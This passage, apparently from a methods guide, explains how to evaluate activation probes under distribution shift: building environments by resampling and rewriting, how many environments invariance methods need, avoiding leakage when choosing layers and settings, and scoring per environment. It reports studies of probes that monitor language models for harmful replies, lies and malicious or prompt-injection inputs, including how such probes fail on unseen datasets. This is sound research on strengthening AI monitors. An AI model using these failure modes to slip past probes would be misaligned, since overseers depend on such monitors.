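The lower averages under stacked shifts come entirely from OLMoE-1B-7B. The other five models average 0.105 and 0.118 there, about the same as under single shifts. Stacking therefore exposed one fragile case that no single shift had revealed. The scores are gains over a baseline that can get worse under a shift, so the gain can hold steady while the probe's own AUROC falls. An evaluator who copies this design should report both the gain and the AUROC.

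Eight attributes form 28 pairs. It makes sense to test only the pairs that occur together in practice, such as long messages in a formal style.

### Natural datasets, rewritten text and resampling

Natural datasets are the most realistic source of environments. Testing the complaint probe on messages from a hotel chain that is not in the training data gives direct evidence of how it performs on hotel messages. But a new dataset usually changes topic, length, style and annotation rules together, so a low score does not show which change caused it.

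Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, assembled 14 test sets for three concepts, mostly from existing data. The four sets for "this situation is high-stakes" vary widely: chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor-patient dialogues, and records of a model calling software tools. For "this reply is harmful", three of the four sets pair each user message with one harmful and one harmless reply. The six sets for "this reply follows the instruction" are paired the same way. A probe that responds only to the topic of the user's message scores at chance on these pairs. Pairing is harder for a concept in the user's message, such as a complaint, because changing the label requires changing the message.

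Rewriting existing messages gives the evaluator more control. The evaluator changes one attribute of each message and compares the probe's scores before and after. Because each message is compared with its own rewrite, differences in content between messages cancel out. However, the rewriter may also change the label or leave traces that don't occur in natural text.

Rewriting also lets the evaluator increase a shift in steps. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this for probes that separate true statements from false ones. They inserted stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters, introduced typing errors, changed the word order, added negations and translated the statements into French and Spanish. The study covers over 2,000 probes, ten models and four datasets. To put the alterations on one scale, they used perplexity:

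PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁, …, u_N are the tokens of the statement and P is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A higher value means that the model finds the text less expected.

Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity and reported its standardised slope. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple true-or-false statements, the linear probe started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and had a slope of −0.43. When the probe was a small neural network, the slope on the same statements was −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B and −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. Slopes are only comparable if the starting scores are similar, because the AUROC of a probe near chance has little room to fall. For this reason, they left the smallest Llama model, whose AUROC on the unaltered statements was only 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

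These results show how well a probe can separate true from false after the alteration, which is closer to what a ceiling probe measures. They do not measure transfer, because each probe was trained as well as tested on altered statements. The difference matters for negation, which had no effect on the AUROC of the activation probes, although Haller and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes fitted on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. The negated statements were still separable, but apparently not by a probe fitted on ordinary ones. To test transfer, an evaluator should fit the probe on the original text, freeze it and then test it on progressively larger shifts.

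Resampling selects messages from an existing pool, without editing them, so that the label and the attribute occur together at a chosen rate. This is the cleanest test for a suspected shortcut because it changes the proportion of each type of message but not the messages within a type. Every message must be labeled for the attribute, and resampling cannot test a value that is missing from the pool, such as Spanish when all the messages are in English.

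### A resampling recipe for 1,000 messages

Suppose again that style is the suspected shortcut. We want environments of 1,000 messages, half of them complaints, with a chosen agreement rate a. Agreement means that a complaint is informal or that another message is formal. The recipe is to sort the pool into four cells by label and style, then draw

- 500a informal complaints and 500a formal non-complaints;
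- 500(1 − a) formal complaints and 500(1 − a) informal non-complaints.

| Cell (invented) | 90% agreement | 50% agreement | 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal complaint | 450 | 250 | 50 |
| Formal complaint | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| Informal, no complaint | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| Formal, no complaint | 450 | 250 | 50 |

Going from 90% to 10% swaps the cell sizes. Complaints and informal messages each still make up 50% of the messages, so neither share can explain a change in score. No message should appear in more than one environment, so building all three takes 750 messages from each cell, or 3,000 in total.

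The rare cells usually limit how large an environment can be. A natural source of 1,000 messages with 90% agreement contains only 50 formal complaints and 50 informal non-complaints. Using all 100 gives an environment of about 110 messages with 10% agreement and leaves none of either kind for training. An evaluator can fill the gap by rewriting informal complaints in a formal style. But if the rare cells contain only rewritten messages and the common cells only originals, the probe can use traces of the rewriting as a new shortcut. Rewriting the same share of messages in all four cells avoids this.

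Testing only the reversed correlation can favor the wrong method. For example, a method might overcorrect for style and return the direction (1, −0.5), which counts informality as evidence against a complaint. The accuracies below use the same two-coordinate activations and noise as before, with a threshold at zero.

| Direction (invented) | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
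| Uses the shortcut, (2, 3.2) | 90% | 73% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| Ignores style, (1, 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Overcorrects, (1, −0.5) | 55% | 64% | 73% | 82% | 92% |

At 10% agreement, the overcorrecting direction performs better than (1, 0), the direction that ignores style. At 90%, the shortcut performs best. At 50%, style carries no information about the label, so relying on it either way can only hurt performance, and (1, 0) performs best. The 50% environment is therefore the best single test of how well a probe detects the concept. The other levels show in which direction the probe relies on style, and how strongly.

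With a fixed threshold, accuracy should change linearly with agreement, because it is a weighted average of the accuracies in the cells. If the measured accuracies deviate from the line by more than sampling error, the cells probably differ between environments in some unintended way. Length is a common cause when informal messages also tend to be shorter. This check is imprecise when cells are small, because an accuracy estimated from 50 messages can have a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

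Every environment needs examples of both classes. AUROC can't be computed without them, and if a training source contains only complaints, a probe can use any quirk of that source as a shortcut for the label. It is also best to include all four combinations of style and label. If style and label always agree, they are the same variable, and no method could learn from that environment alone which one it was supposed to find.

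### How different the environments need to be

Two environments can look unalike to a reader and still be nearly interchangeable for a probe. Checkervarty measured this by asking how many training examples a probe needs. Four language models wrote up to 590 training conversations per concept, each imitating one of the kinds of conversation in the test sets, and the probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT. To each learning curve Checkervarty fitted

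A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of training examples, A(n) is the AUROC, L and U are the curve's lower and upper levels, and k is its steepness. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is called the half-gain size.

For each test set, Checkervarty then compared training on the matching kind, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except the matching one. The table gives medians for the generated conversations.

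| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Gain kept without the matching kind | AUROC when trained on one kind, tested on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

A single kind is about equally easy to learn under all three concepts, but the concepts differ in how much the other kinds help. When Checkervarty cut the training set from 590 examples to 80, the high-stakes probes lost at most about 0.02 of AUROC, while the instruction probes lost up to 0.21. With real conversations, the order was the same but there was less transfer between kinds (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59 in the last column).

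The number of datasets is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a test is. Most probes for high-stakes situations will do well when one of these four kinds is held out, so the test will hardly separate good methods from bad ones. For instruction-following, the result depends heavily on which kind is held out. The geometry of the activations did not predict this difference, since the class-mean directions for different kinds were about as close to orthogonal for high-stakes as for instruction-following. Training on one kind and testing on the others is a more direct check, and it needs only labelled examples.

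Checkervarty also turns the transfer score into a rule for planning the training set. With K kinds and a transfer AUROC of T, the mixed set needs roughly

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as the matching kind would need by itself. For instruction-following on real conversations, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. On generated conversations the rule gave 3.0 against a measured 6.3. It came within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 real test sets and 8 of 13 generated ones, which is good enough for a budget. The ordering of the concepts rests on just three of them, and about a third of the fitted half-gain sizes have confidence intervals spanning more than a factor of ten.

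### How many environments invariance methods need

Methods that use environment labels have a stricter limit, which comes from counting equations. Suppose, as an invented example, that we have two training environments and two possible shortcuts, style and length. The complaint coordinate has mean y as before, each shortcut has its own coordinate, and every coordinate has independent normal noise with variance 1.

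| Mean of coordinate, given label y (invented) | Style | Length | Style + length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 1.6y | 0.4y | 2y |
| Training environment 2 | 1.2y | 0.8y | 2y |
| New environment | −1.6y | −0.4y | −2y |

Neither shortcut is stable, but their sum has the same mean in both training environments, so a method that selects stable features has no basis for rejecting it. The best classifier that uses the complaint coordinate and this sum gets 96% of messages right in both training environments, compared with 84% for the complaint coordinate alone. The combined classifier gets 28% right in the new environment, where both correlations reverse. A third training environment in which the sum had a different mean would have shown that the sum isn't stable.

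Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result. In their model, the label shifts the mean of some features in the same way everywhere, and it shifts d other features in a way that depends on the environment. The observed data are a linear function of both sets of features, and each environment supplies unlimited examples. With E training environments, invariant risk minimization is certain to find the predictor that uses only the stable features if and only if

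E > d

apart from degenerate cases. When E ≤ d, the method can look for a vector p such that

p · μₑ = c σₑ² for every environment e

where μₑ and σₑ² are the mean shift and variance of the unstable features in that environment, and c is a constant. These are E equations in d unknowns, so a solution exists as long as the μₑ are linearly independent. The best weight on this combination is 2c in every environment. It therefore passes the invariance test, and it also lowers the training loss, which makes the method prefer it.

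As with subtracting one environment's difference of means from another's, the limit is E − 1 directions, so a study with five training environments can rule out shortcuts in at most four directions. If the evaluator has only five environments and holds one out each time, each fit uses four and the limit drops to three. Only directions whose relation to the label changes count toward the limit, so thousands of activation coordinates do not by themselves make the problem hopeless. But topic, format, length, style and source could easily take up more than four directions in total.

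The five environments also have to differ along more than one dimension. If only the rate at which style agrees with the label varies, the class means shift along a single line, and five environments are no more useful for this purpose than two. An evaluator who suspects both style and length would do better to vary their rates of agreement with the label separately, for example by adding an environment in which style predicts the label and length doesn't.

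Other methods need fewer environments because they make stronger assumptions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, give two algorithms for the same linear model. One computes the mean activation of the positive class in each environment and keeps only the directions along which those means do not vary. It still needs d + 1 environments. The other uses covariances and needs only two environments, if the variance of the unstable features differs between them. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the covariances differ randomly across environments, and the number it needs grows with the logarithm of d. With k classes, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) reduces the requirement to d/k + 1, rounded up. Five environments and three classes whose means shift independently therefore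 allow for up to 12 unstable directions instead of four.

Chen and colleagues test on environments where the means of the unstable features have the opposite sign. Swapping the cells from 90% to 10% agreement flips the sign of the style coordinate's mean in the same way. They show that in some cases with E ≤ d, any linear classifier that does well enough in training is wrong at least half the time in every reversed environment. Their proof covers both ordinary pooled training and special invariance methods.

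These theorems give guarantees under a simple model, and a method can work in practice with fewer environments than the theory requires. Wang and colleagues applied their first algorithm to the hidden features of trained image and text networks and found consistent improvements in worst-case accuracy. But the guarantees no longer hold if the unstable features affect the data nonlinearly. For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but gets nearly every example wrong after a strong enough reversal. A good result with five environments therefore supports a claim about the attributes that varied among them, but not a claim that the method has removed context in general.

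### Checking the environments before the test

A rewritten complaint is useful only if it is still a complaint. Raters can check this by judging a random sample of original and rewritten messages, shuffled together and shown without labels. In an invented example, raters match the label on 96% of 200 originals and 88% of 200 rewritten messages. The drop of eight percentage points has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the rewriting has probably changed or obscured whether some messages are complaints. If so, even a perfect complaint detector would appear less accurate on the rewritten messages.

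Language models can do most of the rating if people check a share of it. For the instruction-following data, Checkervarty kept a pair of replies only if GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both gave each reply its intended label. People checked 30–40% of the samples for the harmful-reply and instruction-following concepts. Filtering this way tends to keep the easier examples, because judges agree on those more often. The evaluator should apply the same filter to every environment and report how many examples it removed from each.

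Raters should also judge whether the attribute changed as intended. If 20% of the style labels are wrong, regardless of class, an environment with a nominal agreement of 90% has an actual agreement of 74%, and one with a nominal 10% has 26%. The shift between them is then much smaller than the nominal shift, so a shortcut probe will seem more robust than it is.

The evaluator should next remove near-duplicates, both within and between environments. Exact matching misses messages that differ only by a name or an order number, so the evaluator should compare shared word sequences or sentence embeddings (vectors that place similar texts close together). Checkervarty compared every generated training set with the test data in this way and found no exact or near duplicates. Rewritten messages are near-duplicates of their originals by design, so each one needs an identifier that links it to its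 source when the evaluator splits the data.

The last check is to measure the size of the shift. For a resampled environment, the agreement rate measures it directly. For the others, perplexity is a convenient start. Haller and colleagues validated it on a model with public training data, where altered versions of the dataset with higher perplexity contained token sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69). But a small change in perplexity does not prove that a shift is small. Translating their statements hardly raised the perplexity, yet it lowered the AUROC more than the perplexity would have predicted.

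It also helps to compare perplexity and length separately for complaints and other messages. If rewriting made only the complaints longer, the new environment would contain a shortcut that the old one lacked. Correcting such an imbalance with filler can make the results hard to interpret. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lie prompts, the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Either the original probe had relied on length or the filler had an unusual effect on Phi-3, and the results were consistent with both explanations. Choosing honest prompts that were already the right length would have avoided the ambiguity.

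## Splitting the data and selecting settings without leakage

After building the environments, the evaluator has to decide which examples to use for fitting each probe, which for choosing its settings and which for the final test. This split determines what the test score is evidence for. Even with a good split, the score can be inflated if information from the test environment influences the choice of a setting such as the layer.

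### What each split keeps from the probe

| Split | What the probe has never seen (invented complaint example) | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The test messages themselves | It works on more messages from the same mix |
| By group | Any message from the test customers | It works on new customers of the same retailers |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Any message from the test dataset | It works, on average, on new datasets of similar kinds |
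| Leave-one-category-out | Any dataset of the test kind, such as hotel messages | It works on a new kind of dataset |
| Fixed split with a shifted validation set | Any message from the test environment; the settings come from a different new environment | It works under that particular shift |

A random split of messages can put the same customer's messages in both the training and test sets. Suppose every customer wrote five messages and a random fifth of all messages goes into the test set. For any test message, the chance that the customer's other four messages are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test message therefore has another message by the same customer in the training set, and a probe can score higher by recognising people who complain often. Splitting by group keeps each customer's messages in the same set. The same applies to a message and its rewrites,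 and to messages built from one template. However, grouping does not test the probe in a new context, because both sets still contain the same retailers and the same correlation between style and complaints.

A fixed split makes sense when one particular shift matters most. For example, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) fits a spam probe on emails and tests it on text messages. Its main experiments imitate a setting with very few positive examples, so they use no validation set and take the layer from earlier work. An evaluator with more data can choose the settings on a third, shifted environment, as the study of production probes for Gemini does.

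The training data can also be narrow. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a hallucination detector on each of six datasets in turn and tests it on the other five. This suits a user who has labels from only one source, but it doesn't show how well the same method could do with more varied training data.

### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much the choice of split matters. The benchmark contains 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Fomin fitted logistic regression to activations at the end of the user's message. Standard five-fold cross-validation shuffled all the prompts together, so every test fold resembled the training data. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

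With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on the pooled predictions for held-out datasets. Official test sets from six of the training sources gave 0.997, so they did not reveal the drop either. Across four models, the gap between cross-validation and held-out AUROC ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so cross-validation could not show which would transfer worst. Results for single datasets varied even more. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

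Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. These eleven supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier that used only a prompt's source dataset, and always predicted that dataset's majority class, would be right about 90% of the time on this benchmark. A probe could do this because the source dataset can be predicted from the activations. A linear classifier identified it with 89.1% accuracy from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse-autoencoder latents, against a baseline of 5.6%.

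Single-class datasets do not account for the whole gap. On five datasets with both classes, accuracy was 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. This excludes a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and would raise the gap to 41.1 points. The overall gap of 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B looks smaller partly because several benign datasets are easy under either split.

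To find features whose usefulness depends on one dataset, Fomin compared coefficients. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of latent j when the classifier trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset i is missing. The retention of the latent is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

In an invented example with three retailers, a latent for informal style has a coefficient of 0.8 in the full fit and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 when the first, second and third retailers are left out in turn. Its retention is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, so most of its weight depends on the third retailer. A negative retention means the coefficient changed sign.

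Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Adding a dataset changes the full coefficient and all the held-out ones, so retention can rise or fall, and figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. A latent's coefficient can also shrink because the probe shifts weight to a correlated latent. When Fomin removed the identified shortcuts, the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points. Retention is useful for deciding which latents to inspect, but it has not been shown to explain the gap.

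None of seven standard remedies raised the held-out score by more than 0.7 points. Training the probe against a classifier trained to identify the dataset raised it by 0.4 points, and removing shortcut latents from the Gemma probe raised it by 0.7. Two ways of reweighting datasets and one of reweighting attack categories lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0, and balancing the classes made almost no difference. Projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered the score by 1.75 points, whereas projecting out 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of email attacks, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with information that the probe needs. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and did not include invariant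 risk minimisation or CARE among them.

Holding out whole categories instead of single datasets reduced accuracy by a further 2.6 points overall, but accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of indirect attacks were also held out. If all the datasets were built in similar ways, even a leave-one-dataset-out score will overestimate accuracy in live use.

### Language proficiency in unseen corpora

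Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a similar drop for a graded concept. They predicted writers' proficiency levels from 6,049 texts by language learners, drawn from nine corpora in seven languages. They used seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, and five types of probe. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the true levels beyond chance and penalises each mistake by the square of its distance from the true level. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.

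The average probe scored 0.587 on a random fifth of the texts and 0.379 on a held-out corpus. A baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 and 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. A random split alone would have made the probes seem to capture much more about proficiency than these length measures do.

Some of the drop may be concept shift, because the corpora assigned levels differently. One used the average of three raters, one converted pairwise rankings by 37 judges, and another used the level of each learner's course. Holding out one corpus can also leave related ones in training. Three corpora, in Czech, German and Italian, come from the same testing project, and two others are both in Portuguese. When one Portuguese corpus is held out, the other remains in training, so the result cannot support a claim about new languages.

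### Layers, seeds and strengths are fitted too

An evaluator who tries 20 layers and keeps the best has fitted the layer to the data used to score them. The same is true of the token position, regularisation strength, random seed and steering strength. These choices are all part of training, so the evaluator must make them without using any data from the test environment.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data inflates results, using models of brain recordings. Across 36 combinations of benchmark, model and initialisation, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of the combinations, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the final layer only because the layer was chosen on test data.

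The learner-corpus results have the same problem. The best score on held-out corpora, 0.520, came from a linear regression on the embedding model E5-Large, using the layer that did best on the test data. The average over all layers was 0.446. Comparing 0.520 with the baseline's 0.336 is unfair because the baseline had no layer to choose. The average isn't a fair substitute either, since choosing the layer on a sensible validation set might have given a higher score. A fair comparison requires choosing the layer without using the test corpora.

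Token position can matter just as much. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin found that reading the final token of the prompt instead of the last token of the user's message lowered accuracy on LLMail from 71% to 29% but raised it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%. Someone who picked the better position for each test dataset could report 71% and 65%, even though no single probe achieved both. In the comparison across models, Fomin selected layers and positions by accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than 8.0 to 16.5 points.

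Choosing the best seed by its test score has a smaller effect, but it still inflates the result. If a probe's score in the test environment varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten seeds will score about 0.03 above the average. Reporting the average over seeds avoids this.

For steering, the evaluator should choose the sign and strength on prompts from the training environments and then freeze both. Raising the strength in the test environment until the output changes would make almost any direction look effective. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, follows a suitable order. It fitted a probe at every layer on one part of the data, chose and froze the layer on a second part, and kept a third for the final test. It also cautions that the chosen layer's validation score is not independent confirmation, because it is the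 highest of many scores.

### Three rules for choosing settings

If the test environment can't be used to choose settings, the evaluator needs other data for that. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three rules for choosing settings on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets that each contain several environments.

- **Validation on the training environments.** Set aside 20% of each training environment, pool these parts and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
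- **Validation on a left-out training environment.** For each setting, leave out one training environment at a time, average the accuracies on the left-out environments, choose the best setting and refit on all of them. This assumes that environments are random draws from one population.
- **Validation on the test environment.** Choose the setting that does best on a sample from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They include it to see how much better selection could get, and limit each algorithm to 20 settings.

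The complaint example shows what the first two rules can miss. Suppose the evaluator is choosing between the plain difference of means and a version fitted on a sample balanced by style. In the test environment, style and label agree in 10% of examples.

| Training environments (invented, by agreement) | Method | Validation on training environments | Validation on left-out environments | Test environment |
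|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | Difference of means | 86% | 86% | 23% |
| 90% and 80% | Balanced by style | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 90%, 80% and 50% | Difference of means | 79% | 78% | 34% |
| 90%, 80% and 50% | Balanced by style | 84% | 84% | 84% |

In this example, the choice of training environments matters more than the choice of selection rule. With two environments, both rules select the shortcut because style is a good predictor in each. When a third environment with 50% agreement is added, both rules select the balanced version.

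In DomainBed, ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% under the first rule, 63.8% under the second and 68.9% under the third. Most of the difference between the first two comes from the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where accuracy was 52.0% under the first rule and 34.2% under the second. The other six datasets averaged 69.5% and 68.7%. A likely reason is that the coloured digits have only three environments, so using one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training.

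The rule for selecting settings can also change which method scores higher. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when settings for both were selected on the test environment. When settings were selected on training data, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. Tuning invariant risk minimisation on test data and ordinary training on training data would therefore give invariant risk minimisation an apparent advantage of about 18 points.

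Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue for the second rule, and their experiments are closer to probing. They trained linear classifiers on fixed features from an image model, so they only had to tune the regularisation strength. Choosing it on left-out environments gave accuracy similar to or better than choosing it by validation on the training environments. With the larger of two image models, accuracy was 45.4% against 38.8% on wildlife photographs, 74.3% against 70.6% on pictures in different artistic styles, and 80.4% against 80.5% on a third dataset. The rule also led to similar or stronger regularisation. Li and colleagues attribute the opposite finding in DomainBed to the difficulty of tuning whole neural networks by trying only 20 combinations of settings.

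They support this with a bound on the average loss in new environments. One of its terms is

3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training environments and δ sets the confidence level. More examples per environment do not reduce this term. For n = 5 and δ = 0.05 it equals 1.8, while the loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no useful number for a typical probe study. It does support stronger regularisation when the aim is to work in new environments. For linear probes with four or more training environments, the second rule is a reasonable default.

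### Nested selection with five environments

Holding out one environment for testing and another for choosing settings requires two loops. With environments A to E, the procedure is as follows.

1. Set aside E as the test environment.
2. For each setting, fit a probe on B, C and D and score it on A. Do the same with B, C and D as the left-out environment. This takes four fits per setting.
3. Average the four scores for each setting and choose the best.
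4. Refit on A to D with the chosen setting. Compute the scaling and the threshold from these four environments only.
5. Score this probe once on E.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with A, B, C and D as the test environment.

For S settings, this takes 5 × (4S + 1) fits. Five layers, two token positions and three values of λ make 30 settings, so the total is 605 fits. Half of the inner fits are repeats, because a probe fitted on A, B and C can be used both when D is the test environment and when E is. There are ten ways to choose three environments from five, which leaves 10 × 30 + 5 = 305 distinct fits. Linear probes fit quickly, and the language model needs to process each message only once if the evaluator stores the activations.

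The selection criterion in step 3 should match the claim the evaluator plans to make. In an invented example, layer 12 scores 0.86, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.81 on the four left-out environments, and layer 20 scores 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.65. Layer 20 has the better average (0.86 against 0.84), but layer 12 has the better worst score (0.81 against 0.65). An evaluator who plans to report the worst-environment score should also select by that score, and so choose layer 12.

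The five test scores can come from five different settings. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, objects that this may not reflect real use, where one model has to handle many unseen environments. The scores evaluate the whole procedure, including how it chooses settings, rather than one finished probe. To get a probe for use, the evaluator repeats the selection with all five environments, which takes 5 × 30 fits on four environments each, and then fits a final probe on all five with the chosen settings. If the chosen layer differs widely between the five rounds, the evaluator should report this, because the final probe's layer then depends partly on chance.

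An evaluator can also use those 150 fits to check how well validation ranked the 30 settings. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), a study of molecules and proteins, measures this with "rank transfer", the rank correlation between the candidates' losses in validation and in deployment. For each test environment, the evaluator can compare the settings' ranking in step 3 with their ranking on that environment. A correlation near 1 means that validation ordered the settings well. If it is near zero, the selection was little better than a random draw, and a method's low score may reflect poor selection rather than a poor method. This check has to come after the test scores are final, because changing the selection rule in response would use the test data.

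### Leaks and how they show

| Leak | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Choosing the layer, position, seed or strength on the test environment | The score falls when a validation set makes the choice |
| Choosing the direction's sign on the test environment | AUROC is never below 0.5, even where the correlation reverses |
| Normalising with test data | Accuracy changes with the share of positives in the test batch |
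| Sharing templates, customers or rewrites between training and test | Test messages with a close match in training score much better than the rest |
| Setting the search range from earlier test results | The scores give no sign; only a fresh environment can reveal it |

Normalising with test data can make an evaluation misleading, even though it uses no labels. In the environment where every message is informal, complaints score 8.4 on average along the shortcut direction and other messages score 4.4. If half the messages are complaints, the probe is right 55% of the time with the old threshold of zero. Subtracting the test environment's own mean of 6.4 moves the class means to +2 and −2 and raises accuracy to 70%. This works only because the classes are balanced. If 1% of the messages are complaints, the mean is 4.44, and the probe wrongly flags 50% of the other messages after the subtraction,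 compared with 30% when the classes are balanced. Adapting to unlabelled data from a new environment can be legitimate, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it as a different problem, domain adaptation. Evaluators should report it separately and give every method the same unlabelled data.

Examples from a held-out dataset may still appear in the training data if other datasets contain copies of them. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. When one of these datasets is the test set, the copies remain in training, so removing duplicates would probably lower the held-out scores. Earlier versions of DomainBed's rotated-digits dataset had a similar problem, because they built every environment from the same 1,000 digits at different angles and the test digits therefore also appeared in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each environment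 its own digits.

Leakage through the search range is the hardest kind to detect. Yu points out that researchers can follow DomainBed's protocol exactly and still leak information if they used test results to decide which settings to include in the search. A probe study leaks information this way when it searches only layers 15 to 25 because an earlier paper found them best on the same test datasets. Evaluators can reduce the risk by fixing the range before looking at any test scores, and by keeping one environment untouched until all other decisions are final.

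## Scoring detection in held-out environments

Once the probe, its settings and its threshold are final, the evaluator runs the probe on every held-out environment. The evaluator computes several scores because AUROC can stay close to 1 while the probe misses many more positives at a low false positive rate.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AUROC in each environment | Whether positives still score above negatives there |
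| TPR and FPR at a threshold fixed beforehand | How the probe performs for users who have no local labels |
| TPR after resetting the threshold to the target FPR | How it performs for users who do have local labels |
| Calibration error | How far the scores are from true probabilities |
| Transfer gap | How much performance the probe loses by leaving its training environments |
| Mean and worst score over environments | Performance in a typical new context and in a bad one |

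### One AUROC per environment

Pooling predictions from several environments can lower the AUROC even when the probe ranks examples perfectly within each one. In an invented example, the positives in environment A score 2 and 3 and the negatives score 0 and 1. Environment B has the same scores plus 10. Each environment has an AUROC of 1.0 because every positive outranks every negative. Pooling gives four positives and four negatives, or 16 pairs. The two positives from B outrank all four negatives, which makes eight correctly ranked pairs. The two positives from A outrank only the two negatives from A, which adds four more. The pooled AUROC is therefore 12/16 = 0.75, and the drop is due entirely to the offset of 10.

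The same thing happened to real probes in *Latent Undertow*. The researchers held out each dataset in turn and computed an AUROC for each of the seven that contain both classes.

| Probe | Mean of the seven AUROCs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention-weighted mean of all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 |
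| Maximum over all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 |

The attention probe ranks first of the five by the mean but only third by the pooled figure. Part of the offset may come from the procedure, since the probe is refitted for each held-out dataset and nothing keeps the refits' scores on the same scale.

Pooling can also make a useless probe look good. Suppose A contains one complaint and nine other messages, B contains nine complaints and one other message, and the probe gives every message in A a score of 0 and every message in B a score of 1. The AUROC within each environment is 0.5, because all the scores are tied and a tie counts as half a win. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because the probe separates the environments and most of the complaints are in B. This can happen whenever the datasets in a collection differ in their share of positives.

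The pooled figure matters if the same threshold has to be used in both environments. In the first example, a threshold of 1.5 flags everything in B, and a threshold of 11.5 misses every positive in A. An evaluator who reports the pooled figure for this reason should use one frozen probe and mix the environments in realistic proportions.

### AUROC below 0.5

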